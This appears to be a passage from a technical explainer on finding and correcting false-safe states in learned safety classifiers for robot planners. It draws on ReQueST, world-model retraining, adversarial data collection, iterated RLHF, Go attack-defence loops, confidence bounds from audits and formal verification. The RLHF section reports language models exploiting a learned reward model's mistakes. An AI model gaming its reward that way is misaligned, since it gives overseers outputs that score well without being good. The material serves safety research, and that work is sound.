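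A planner that generates the queries also violates the smoothness condition, because it concentrates on a few high-scoring states, often at the edge of what the label allows. The speed limit on the bend has a finite VC dimension but an infinite Littlestone dimension, so the guarantee covers it for smooth situations but not for queries that a planner keeps placing at the boundary. Plaut and colleagues show that a finite VC dimension is enough for some classes when an opponent chooses the situations, but leave open whether it is enough in general.

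The mentor's agent asks less often over time but may never stop. For n = 1, the bound on the number of questions in T steps grows roughly as T^(5/6). Ignoring constants, that allows up to 100,000 questions in the first million steps and 10 billion in the first trillion. ReQueST stops asking before deployment, so the agent has nobody to ask about a false-safe state that the search missed.

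## What happens over repeated rounds in practice?

The bounds in the previous section don't predict how quickly errors disappear when a neural network assigns the label. Measuring this requires repeating the search against each corrected model for several rounds, counting the new errors in each round and checking whether old ones return. The published ReQueST studies don't provide that measurement, because the study with human labellers ran only two rounds and the comparisons with a simulated labeller tracked accuracy or reward rather than the number of new false-safe states per round. Most of the evidence comes from loops that corrected something other than a safety label, such as a world model's predictions or a Go program's moves.

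### Retraining a world model on its planner's trajectories

Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, started from DINO-WM, the released world model that failed on the Wall task, and retrained it in two ways. Online world modelling resembles the labelling loop, with a simulator as the labeller:

1. Take the first and last states of a recorded trajectory.
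2. Have a gradient planner search the world model for actions that lead from one to the other.
3. Run those actions in the simulator and encode the resulting images.
4. Add the actions and the true latent states to the training data, retrain the world model, and plan again.

Adversarial world modelling uses neither a planner nor a simulator. For each recorded step, it makes small changes to the latent state and the action, in the direction that most increases the prediction error. It then trains the model to predict the recorded next state anyway:

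```
minimise over f:   max over small δ_z, δ_a  of  ‖ f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z_next ‖²
```

Here f is the world model, z is the latent state, a is the action, z_next is the recorded next latent state, and the two δ terms are the changes.

The researchers then ran the gradient planner, with replanning, on 50 problems per task. In PointMaze, a ball has to cross a maze, and in Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target.

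| Task | Original model | Retrained on planner's trajectories | Retrained on perturbed recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| Reacher | 42% | – | 76% |

Retraining on the planner's own trajectories helped on one of three tasks, while the perturbed recordings helped on all four tasks. The perturbed recordings also raised the score on two tasks in which a robot arm rearranges a rope or a pile of particles, although the gain with the particles was small.

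On PushT, the original model was less accurate on the planner's trajectories than on recorded ones. Online world modelling removed this gap by correcting prediction errors that its search found, but the success rate stayed at 76%, possibly because gradient planners also get stuck when the predicted cost has many small dips. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that training on perturbed recordings made the predicted cost smoother.

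The corrections didn't always carry over to a different planner either. When the cross-entropy planner used the model retrained on the gradient planner's trajectories and the agent didn't replan, success rose from 78% to 90% on PushT but fell from 90% to 62% on PointMaze. With replanning, success on PointMaze rose from 90% to 96%.

On Wall, the same planner succeeded without replanning 54% of the time after this retraining, compared with 32% in the researchers' own run of the original model. Tian and colleagues corrected the faulty position records instead and reached 82% on their own set of problems. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that training on more trajectories from the planner is a poor substitute for fixing a known fault in the data.

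Parthasarathy and colleagues don't show how errors change from round to round. They used 6,000 planner trajectories for PushT, 500 for PointMaze and 1,920 for Wall, with a single pass of training, but they don't give a number of rounds. Their results compare the model before and after this training.

The tasks also contained no hazards, and the more successful method could cause errors near one. Training on perturbed recordings assumes that a slightly different action leads to the same next state. Near a cliff edge, a slightly different action can determine whether a robot falls, so the method could train the world model to fail to predict the fall. Nobody would notice this error because the perturbed examples aren't checked.

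### Twenty rounds with people searching for errors

The longest of these loops used people to search for errors. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers to fool a language model that judged whether a sentence followed from a short passage. The workers wrote sentences about ten passages and saw the model's answer to each sentence. They earned a bonus for every sentence that fooled the model but that other workers could label correctly.

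Each of the 20 rounds produced 550 sentences. At least three other people labelled each sentence without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded sentences whose labellers disagreed too much. The team then retrained the model on everything collected so far, and the next round's workers tried to fool the new version.

As a control, a second group of workers attacked a copy of the original model that the team never retrained. Over the 20 rounds, the share of sentences that fooled the retrained model fell, while the share that fooled the copy stayed roughly constant. If tired or careless workers had caused the drop, both shares should have fallen.

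Workers needed new tricks against the retrained model, so the falling share could mean either that few errors were left or that the workers couldn't think of where to look. The control can't settle which, because a trick that worked on the fixed copy in round 1 still worked in round 20, and workers could keep using it without looking for new kinds of error.

Results on a separate test set are some evidence that the model had improved. Experts wrote the set's roughly 1,000 sentences without trying to fool any particular model. After 20 rounds, the model trained on adversarial sentences made 26% fewer errors on this set than one trained on sentences that workers had written without a model to fool. But the ordinary sentences gave better results for the first four rounds, so researchers who stopped after two or three could have concluded that collecting adversarial sentences was a waste of effort.

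The label check also removed some of the hardest cases. The team discarded 37% of the sentences written against the retrained model and 30% of those written without a model. Some were spam or ungrammatical. Others may have exposed real model errors, but people couldn't agree on the correct label, so these would be missing from both the training data and the error count.

### Reward models for language models

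Companies often train language models to produce answers that a learned reward model scores highly, and the training can exploit the reward model's mistakes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of correction. In each round, the current language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a much larger reward model, standing in for human judges, picked the better answer. They retrained a small reward model on these choices, then trained the language model to score highly on it. In the first round, the larger model's scores fell below zero once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point, but by the fourth round they stayed positive at the same distance. Improvements levelled off after three rounds, and some exploitation remained.

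Keeping the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones. When Wolf and colleagues restarted the language model from its original version each time, results improved in every round. When they continued from the previous round's model, its answers became less varied, and its average score from the larger model stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A model with less varied answers explores few new ones, so it can stop exposing errors in the reward model while many remain.

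### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

In the board game Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The open-source program KataGo plays Go far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that beats it. This program lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps, called visits, before each move, though 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. One of the researchers learned to win the same way without a computer.

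KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that arise in this attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, compared several later versions, each facing an attacker that researchers had trained further against that version or a close relative:

| KataGo version | Time spent training on attack positions | Games won by the new ring attacker at 4,096 visits |
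|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% |

Fixing known attacks on KataGo didn't stop new ones. In February 2024, the developers added positions to its training from two attackers that had beaten the December version. One of them then won only 3% of its games against the May version, down from 65%, and the other won none of 200, down from 91%. But a new attacker won 75% of its games against the May version, after extra training that took 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of work by one graphics processor). The rise from 47% to 75% doesn't prove that KataGo became easier to beat, because the attackers had different amounts of training.

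Tseng and colleagues also ran a loop of nine rounds, starting from the 2022 version. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. They then froze the defender and trained the attacker further against it. They usually started with the defender searching very little and let it search more as the attacker improved.

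| Round | GPU-days spent on the defender | GPU-days spent on the attacker | Most visits the attacker trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training against, as long as it used 256 visits.

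The ninth attacker, which trained for longer, beat every defender in the series, including those that had looked robust. After round 8, the loop might have seemed to be converging. The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against their own defenders once those defenders searched a little, and none of the attackers from rounds 5 to 8 got far enough to train against defenders using more than 64 visits. The researchers think the weaker attackers had got stuck on poor strategies.

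The ninth attacker won 59% of its games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its whole training history used 26% as much computation as the defender's.

The researchers trained two new attackers to test the final defender against opponents that had not taken part in the loop. The first started from an early version of the original attacker, before it had learned to use the ring. Trained with 5% of the defender's training computation, it won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits. The second started from the finished original attacker and won 91%. When the defender used 4,096 visits, the two won only 4% and 5%. The original attacker had won 97% against the undefended program with that many visits, so the nine rounds made a new attack harder.

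Both new attackers found another way to capture a ring, as had all nine attackers in the loop. The attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. An amateur who understands the trick can avoid nearly all of these traps, but the defender had to learn each version separately. Changing the type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either. The team built a Go program on a vision transformer instead of KataGo's type of network, and it lost 78% of its games to a new ring attacker.

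### How a Go opponent differs from a planner

An attacker in Go can use any weakness that makes its opponent lose. A planner seeks reward, so it finds unsafe states marked as safe only when they lie on rewarding routes. The safety labels could therefore be correct on every state the planner reaches and still be wrong on states that a search for hazards would find.

A Go attacker can also develop a strategy over hundreds of GPU-days, whereas an ordinary planner starts a new search each time and may spend a few seconds on it. But the attackers could query KataGo's network and couldn't follow its gradients. ReQueST's search can follow gradients, which makes some errors much easier to find.

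A labelling loop for a robot might have more trouble than the Go experiment, even with a weaker search, because it lacks Go's exact rules and undisputed winner. It might also have less trouble, because a robot's task may offer fewer ways to fail than a game in which an opponent responds to every move. The Go results show that nine rounds can leave a whole class of errors uncorrected, but the win rates don't estimate how many false-safe states a planner would find.

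### Has the search stopped looking elsewhere?

The number of counterexamples found in a round depends on how many errors remain and what fraction of them the search finds. Suppose the search found 10 counterexamples in the first round and one in the tenth. If it found half of the errors within reach in both rounds, the number of those errors fell from 20 to 2. But there could still be 20 if the search now finds only one in twenty.

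Running the current search against the first label helps distinguish these cases. A search that still works should find about 10 of the original 20 errors, while one that has deteriorated should find about one. Wallace and colleagues' fixed model served a similar purpose.

This check can miss a search that has become too specialised. In Go, new attackers usually beat old defenders, even when they had trouble with the current one. A planner has no learned strategy to repeat, but its search can still become too specialised if it always begins from the same few real frames, uses the same horizon or refines the previous round's plan. Other starting states, longer plans or a different type of planner may expose errors that the usual search never reaches.

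Continuing an existing search can work better than starting a new one. At 4,096 visits, the ninth Go attacker, which had trained through every round, won more than half its games against the final defender, while both newly trained attackers almost always lost. Anyone who tested only the new attackers would have underestimated the defender's remaining weakness.

Slow progress is also hard to interpret. The original Go attacker improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. In round 7, the researchers had planned to stop after 200 million training steps, but the attacker began to improve faster at 190 million, so they continued. If they had planned slightly fewer steps, they would have recorded a weaker attack, and the defender would have looked safer.

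### Has the classifier become too cautious?

Counterexamples also become rare if the label marks so much as unsafe that the planner hardly moves. Suppose engineers give the planner 100 tasks in each round:

| | Round 1 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that stand still | 0 | 60 |
| Plans that move | 100 | 40 |
| Plans with a hazard | 12 | 4 |
| Hazard rate over all plans | 12% | 4% |
| Hazard rate among plans that move | 12% | 10% |

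The overall rate of running into hazards has fallen by two thirds, but almost all of the improvement comes from plans that keep the agent still. When the agent moves, it is nearly as likely to run into a hazard as before.

Engineers can detect this by including tasks with known safe solutions and recording how many the planner completes. They also need to look for false alarms directly, for instance with minimum-reward queries.

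The Go loop had a similar drawback. The final defender lost 66% of its games to the undefended version when both used 4,096 visits, even though 82% of its training games were ordinary games against itself. Someone tracking only the attackers' win rate could have seen it fall without noticing that the program was getting worse at normal play.

### Have old errors come back?

Retraining can undo earlier corrections. Suppose a loop finds 8, 6, 4 and 2 new false-safe states in four rounds, each time in a different part of the map. If the classifier trains only on the latest labels, half of the 18 states corrected in the first three rounds might become false-safe again. The falling counts would then make it look as if few errors remain, even though nine have returned in areas the loop no longer searches.

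In Go, Tseng and colleagues found that a defender given at least 16 visits could typically beat all the earlier attackers as well as the latest. This is probably because the training data still included the games from every previous round, which the researchers say they hadn't planned. Their result doesn't show what would have happened without the old games.

A labelling loop can quickly test each new label on all the stored counterexamples. But a label can fit those states and still be wrong about the states next to them. Repeating the old searches, with the same starting states and settings, checks those neighbouring states too.

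Tseng and colleagues played every attacker in the series against every defender. They tested for forgetting by playing new defenders against old attackers. Playing new attackers against old defenders showed which defenders had looked robust only because their own attackers were weak.

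## When can the search stop, and what may then be claimed?

The number of counterexamples can fall while many errors remain, so engineers need another reason to end the loop. The published methods stop when the user is satisfied, when the labelling budget runs out or when the queries become familiar. None of these rules measures the remaining errors. Engineers can measure them by freezing the label and searching it for errors again, but the result applies only to searches like the one they ran.

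### Reasons to stop

Reddy and colleagues let the user decide when to stop. The queries show what the classifiers have learned, so the user can stop once the maximum-reward queries look good, the minimum-reward queries look bad, and the disagreement queries are hard to judge. If the user finds the disagreement queries easy, the classifiers still have something to learn.

Each round of ReQueST produces only one query of each kind, so a user may be satisfied after seeing very few. Even if queries were independent, a search that returns a false-safe state 45% of the time would produce five maximum-reward queries in a row without a mistake about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

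Stopping when the budget runs out gives no evidence about the remaining errors. It also leaves the final label untested, because the last round ends with retraining, which can create new false-safe states, and no search follows.

The loop that Chirra and colleagues built stops querying the evaluator when trajectories no longer contain enough new states. This criterion measures what the evaluator has seen, not what the classifier has learned. In Point Circle, a simulated task in which a robot must stay inside a boundary, the trained agents still broke the rule on 1.9% of steps on average, although no violations were allowed. The best run of a standard algorithm given the true rule broke it on 0.4% of steps, so the learned classifier probably accounts for only part of the violations.

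The fourth option is an audit. Engineers freeze the label, draw fresh pairs of starting states and goals, run the planner once for each pair, and have the labeller check every state on the plans it returns. They don't retrain on the answers during the audit. An audit can miss any false-safe state that this planner doesn't reach from these starting states, but a clean result supports a numerical claim.

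### What a clean audit shows

Let p be the chance that one search returns a plan with a false-safe state. If the searches are independent, the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean audit would have only a 5% chance:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05      so      p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3/n
```

For 300 clean searches, the upper bound p is 0.99% per search. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty audits of this size would come out clean. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean searches.

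A small test can't rule out a substantial failure rate, even if every trial succeeds. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner for two simulated robot arms that had to move a rope past an obstacle. The rope avoided the obstacle in all 35 trials. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is still 8.2%.

The bound is also per search, so the risk grows with the number of searches. At 1% per search, a robot that makes 100 independent searches has a 63% chance of choosing at least one plan with a false-safe state.

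A robot that replans at every step runs many nearly identical searches. If an audit takes its 300 searches from ten tasks, they may provide little more information than ten independent searches. In that case engineers should count tasks rather than searches, and call a task clean only if every plan in it is clean.

### When the bound no longer holds

The label has to stay the same throughout the audit. If the audit finds a false-safe state and engineers retrain the classifier, they need to audit the new label separately, using new starting states.

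Repeating audits until one comes out clean raises the chance of passing a model by luck. Suppose 1% of searches would still find an unsafe state marked safe after each of ten rounds of retraining, and each round is followed by an audit of 300 searches. Each audit has about a 5% chance of being clean, so the chance that at least one is clean is about 40%. Engineers who plan for at most two audits can keep the total chance to at most 5% by allowing each a 2.5% chance of coming out clean at that 1% rate, which takes about 370 searches per audit.

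The measured hazard rate will be too low if the labeller misses hazards. If the labeller misses one in five, a true rate of 1.2% will be measured as about 1%. Engineers can estimate the miss rate by mixing clips of known hazards into the audit. If the labeller catches all 50 known hazards, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 6%, provided they are as hard to recognise as the ones the planner might find. If a hazard never shows in the picture, an audit that finds no hazards puts no upper limit on how often it occurs.

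The audit's starting states have to resemble those in use, and its planner has to be the one the robot will run, with the same settings. Suppose a false-safe shortcut lies on one in 100,000 candidate plans and outscores every safe plan. If the candidates are independent, a planner that compares 300 of them chooses the shortcut in 0.3% of searches. An audit of 300 such searches has a 41% chance of never choosing it, and the resulting upper bound of 1% would be correct. If engineers then let the planner compare 9,000 candidates, it chooses the shortcut in 8.6% of searches. The audit doesn't cover this new search, even though the label hasn't changed. A longer search can also exploit more of the world model's prediction errors, as it did in the Wall task.

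The search that generated the training queries is poorly suited to auditing the classifier. The classifier has already been trained on everything that search found, so the errors that remain are mostly ones the search has trouble finding. For example, a gradient search can get stuck where small changes to the actions don't change the score. If the same search is used for the audit, it will often get stuck in the same places, and a finding of no errors will apply only to gradient searches.

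Auditing with the deployed planner gives a bound on errors in the plans the robot will carry out. If that planner was also used for training, the bound still holds when the audit uses fresh starting states, but the audit gives little information about errors that other searches would find. A second, stronger search can look for errors the deployed planner misses. Once the errors it finds go into the training data, it is also a training search, so the next audit needs a different one.

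### What a proof adds

Random tests can miss a rare failure almost every time. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined policies for CartPole, a task in which a cart must keep a pole upright without leaving its track. One policy had a nearly perfect average score but failed from 12 of 100 million randomly drawn starting states. A test of 1,000 randomly started episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of including a failure.

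VESPA replaces the random tests with a verifier that checks every starting state at once. It works on policies in the form of a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. One step of the check works like this:

1. Represent the possible states as a box, with a range for each variable.
2. Cut the box wherever the tree would choose a different action.
3. Use the known equations of motion to calculate a new box for each piece, large enough to contain every state that could come next.
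4. Check whether any new box extends outside the safe region.

If no region reaches a failure within the chosen number of steps, VESPA has proved that the policy is safe for that long. Otherwise it returns the regions that do, traces each one back several steps to a point where the policy might still avoid the failure, and starts half of the next training episodes at those points. Then it checks the retrained policy.

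A "safe" verdict is a proof, but the boxes may include states that can't occur, so an "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm. Suppose the cart's position is between 2.0 and 2.2, its speed is between 0.1 and 0.3 per step, and the track ends at 2.4. The next box runs from 2.1 to 2.5, which crosses the end of the track. But if a cart at 2.0 always moves at 0.3 and a cart at 2.2 always moves at 0.1, both end up at 2.3. The box extends to 2.5 because it doesn't record how speed depends on position.

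False alarms were rare in the second task, MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley and fails if it doesn't reach the goal within 200 steps. In a separate check of the original policies, 98.6% of the starting regions that VESPA couldn't prove safe contained a failure.

None of the MountainCar policies passed verification at the start. After up to five rounds of training, VESPA proved the policy safe from every starting state in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 of 60 for the same loop without the counterexamples. On CartPole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 64 to at least 93, compared with at least 85 without the counterexamples. No CartPole run was proved safe for the full 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The CartPole policies also got worse at balancing for the full 500 steps of an episode, and their average score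 fell from 496 to 423.

A verifier could replace the planner in the labelling loop. It would check whether any allowed plan can reach a state that the safety label marks as safe but a trusted rule marks as unsafe. Any real counterexample would be a false-safe state, and the classifier could learn from a whole region of such states at once. If the verifier found no counterexample, no planner could find one from the same starting region within the same number of steps, however long it searched.

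VESPA doesn't do this yet. It corrects the policy and has no learned label. It also needs exact, deterministic equations for the environment's dynamics and a formula for the safe region. CartPole has four variables and MountainCar has two, while the latent states in earlier sections have up to several hundred. A verifier for the loop would have to pass regions of latent states through a neural world model, and its proof would cover only the model's predictions, not the robot's movements.

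Engineers who have no trusted rule can still prove that no plan enters a state that the label marks as unsafe, but this proof is much weaker because the label can miss unsafe states. In the ledge example, the ground crumbled within 5 cm of the edge, but one label marked only distances below 2 cm as unsafe. A verifier could prove that the robot always stays at least 2 cm from the edge, and the robot could still fall at 4 cm. If the planner already discards every plan that contains a state marked unsafe, its plans avoid those states even without the proof.

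*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) starts from known unsafe regions in the original state space and constructs a set of latent states that covers all of them, with a confidence that the designer chooses. At that confidence, the set misses no known hazard, but someone has to specify the hazards first.

### Safety margins

A robot will probably still have some false-safe states after the loop ends. One precaution is to make the classifier stricter, so that it accepts only actions it rates as clearly safe. Mootz and colleagues did this in their ball maze using 598 recorded hazards kept out of training. To accept at most 2% of hazards, they sorted the 598 by danger score, took the 11th lowest score as the threshold, and refused every action that scored at least that high. The 2% limit holds only if the encoder and classifier were fixed before anyone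 looked at these hazards, and it doesn't yet extend to actions proposed by a planner.

Tightening the margin by lowering the limit from 2% to 0.2% raised the share of safe actions refused from 30% to 67% with the world model's original latent state, and from 16% to 28% with the separate safety encoder.

The planner that Nath and colleagues tested also keeps a margin for wrong predictions. They measured the world model's errors on recorded transitions kept out of training and found a limit that covered nearly all of the errors. The planner calculates how far errors within that limit could push the robot off its plan, which gives a tube of possible states around the plan. It accepts a plan only if the classifier marks the whole tube as safe. For a total risk of 5% over ten steps, each step may have a risk of 0.5%, and setting the error limit for that risk takes at least 199 recorded transitions.

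In the rope task, a planner with no safety constraint reached every goal but avoided the obstacle in only 54% of trials. Planners that required the plan itself to be safe, without a tube, avoided it in 69% to 78%. With the tube, the planner always avoided the obstacle and reached the goal in 89% of trials. In another task, an arm had to keep its gripper below a height limit, and it exceeded that limit in two of 35 trials even with the tube.

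The guarantee covers only whether the true latent state stays inside the tube, and it assumes that errors during use resemble the recorded ones. If the tube passes through an unsafe state that the model marks as safe, the planner accepts the plan.

### Adapting while the robot runs

Refusing to enter unfamiliar states is another precaution, but it can leave the robot stuck. *When World Models Lie* compared several safety filters on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. In some tests, the researchers delayed the camera images or changed the time between the world model's predictions. UNISafe, which takes this precaution, had the fewest failures in these tests, but it stalled and left many tasks unfinished.

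The paper's filter becomes more cautious only when the world model's predictions turn out to be wrong. It uses the size of recent prediction errors in the latent space to set a radius around the next prediction, then searches inside that radius for the least safe state. If that state is too dangerous, a backup policy takes over.

In the experiments, the radius started at the 80th percentile of recent errors. If the next error was larger than the radius, the percentile rose to the 84th, and if the error was smaller, the percentile fell to the 79th. A fixed maximum radius stops the search from considering latent states that correspond to nothing physical.

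When the images and timing were normal, this filter had the fewest failures and completed about as many tasks as the others. With the disturbances, it completed the most tasks but left more unfinished than before, because the arm's usual controller had not learned how to continue after the backup policy pulled the arm back. The paper describes this as a reasonable tradeoff, since an unfinished task leaves the vase intact and the arm can try again.

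The researchers also replayed 120 recorded throws on a real arm that used a dustpan to toss a tomato into a bin, running each throw with four filters for 480 runs. With delayed images, the best of the other filters rescued half as many failed throws as the adaptive one. Because the replays followed fixed recordings, the researchers couldn't tell whether a filter would make the arm stall. The adaptive filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but within the 67 milliseconds available.

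The paper proves a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but the limit is loose. With the simulation settings, it is 30% of an episode's steps plus 17 steps, so the error could exceed the radius on 47 steps of a 100-step episode. The limit holds with 95% probability, and only if the new episode resembles the ones used to set the maximum radius. A step isn't necessarily safe even when the error is within the radius, and the paper doesn't claim a formal safety guarantee.

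This kind of adaptation does little about a false-safe state that the world model predicts correctly. When the robot on the ledge stops 4 cm from the edge, as predicted, the prediction error is zero, so the filter does not become more cautious. The wrong label still marks the position as safe, and only a margin that was already wide enough would help.

### An audit record for one imaginary robot

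A wheeled robot carries crates across a loading bay with an open edge. It plans each delivery once and carries out the whole plan. The planner discards any plan with a state marked unsafe, and the robot stays where it is if no plan is left. The labeller is a simulator that replays each plan and checks the true states. Every delivery in the tests has a known safe route.

The team trains with a gradient search and audits with the deployed planner, which samples its candidates. The team plans for at most two audits of 370 searches each. It retrains both the safety label and the world model after every training round.

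| Stage | Search | Searches | Plans that move | Counterexamples (wrong label) | Unsafe plans from wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Gradient | 200 | 200 | 31 | 9 |
| Round 2 | Gradient | 200 | 196 | 12 | 6 |
| Round 3 | Gradient | 200 | 191 | 5 | 2 |
| Round 4 | Gradient | 200 | 188 | 1 | 1 |
| Round 5 | Gradient | 200 | 187 | 0 | 0 |
| First audit | Deployed planner | 370 | 341 | 2 | 0 |
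| Round 6 | Gradient | 200 | 185 | 0 | 0 |
| Second audit | Deployed planner | 370 | 330 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra check | Deployed planner with 30 times as many candidates | 100 | 91 | 0 | 0 |

After round 5, the gradient search found no more false-safe states, but the deployed planner found two more. The team added them to the training data for round 6, then froze the label and the world model. The frozen label correctly marks all 51 stored counterexamples as unsafe.

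In the second audit, the robot stayed put in 40 of 370 deliveries, so 11% of the work would not get done. Those 40 plans couldn't have failed, so the team leaves them out of the bound. With 330 clean plans and a 2.5% chance of error allowed for each of the two audits, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/330), or 1.1%.

The extra check supports only a bound of about 3% for the longer search, so the team can't switch to that search and still claim the 1.1% bound. If the check had found a false-safe state, correcting it would have changed the label and required another audit.

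If the robot carries out 40 such plans a day, a rate of 1.1% would mean an accident about every two days. The true rate may be far lower, but the audit can't show that. To support a claim of at most one accident a year, the team would need about 54,000 clean plans. The simulator also has only dry floors, so the audit provides no evidence about wet ones. The team may write:

> With 95% confidence, at most 1.1% of the plans that move this robot would take it into a state the simulator counts as unsafe, provided that the label, the world model and the planner are unchanged since the second audit and that deliveries resemble those sampled in it.
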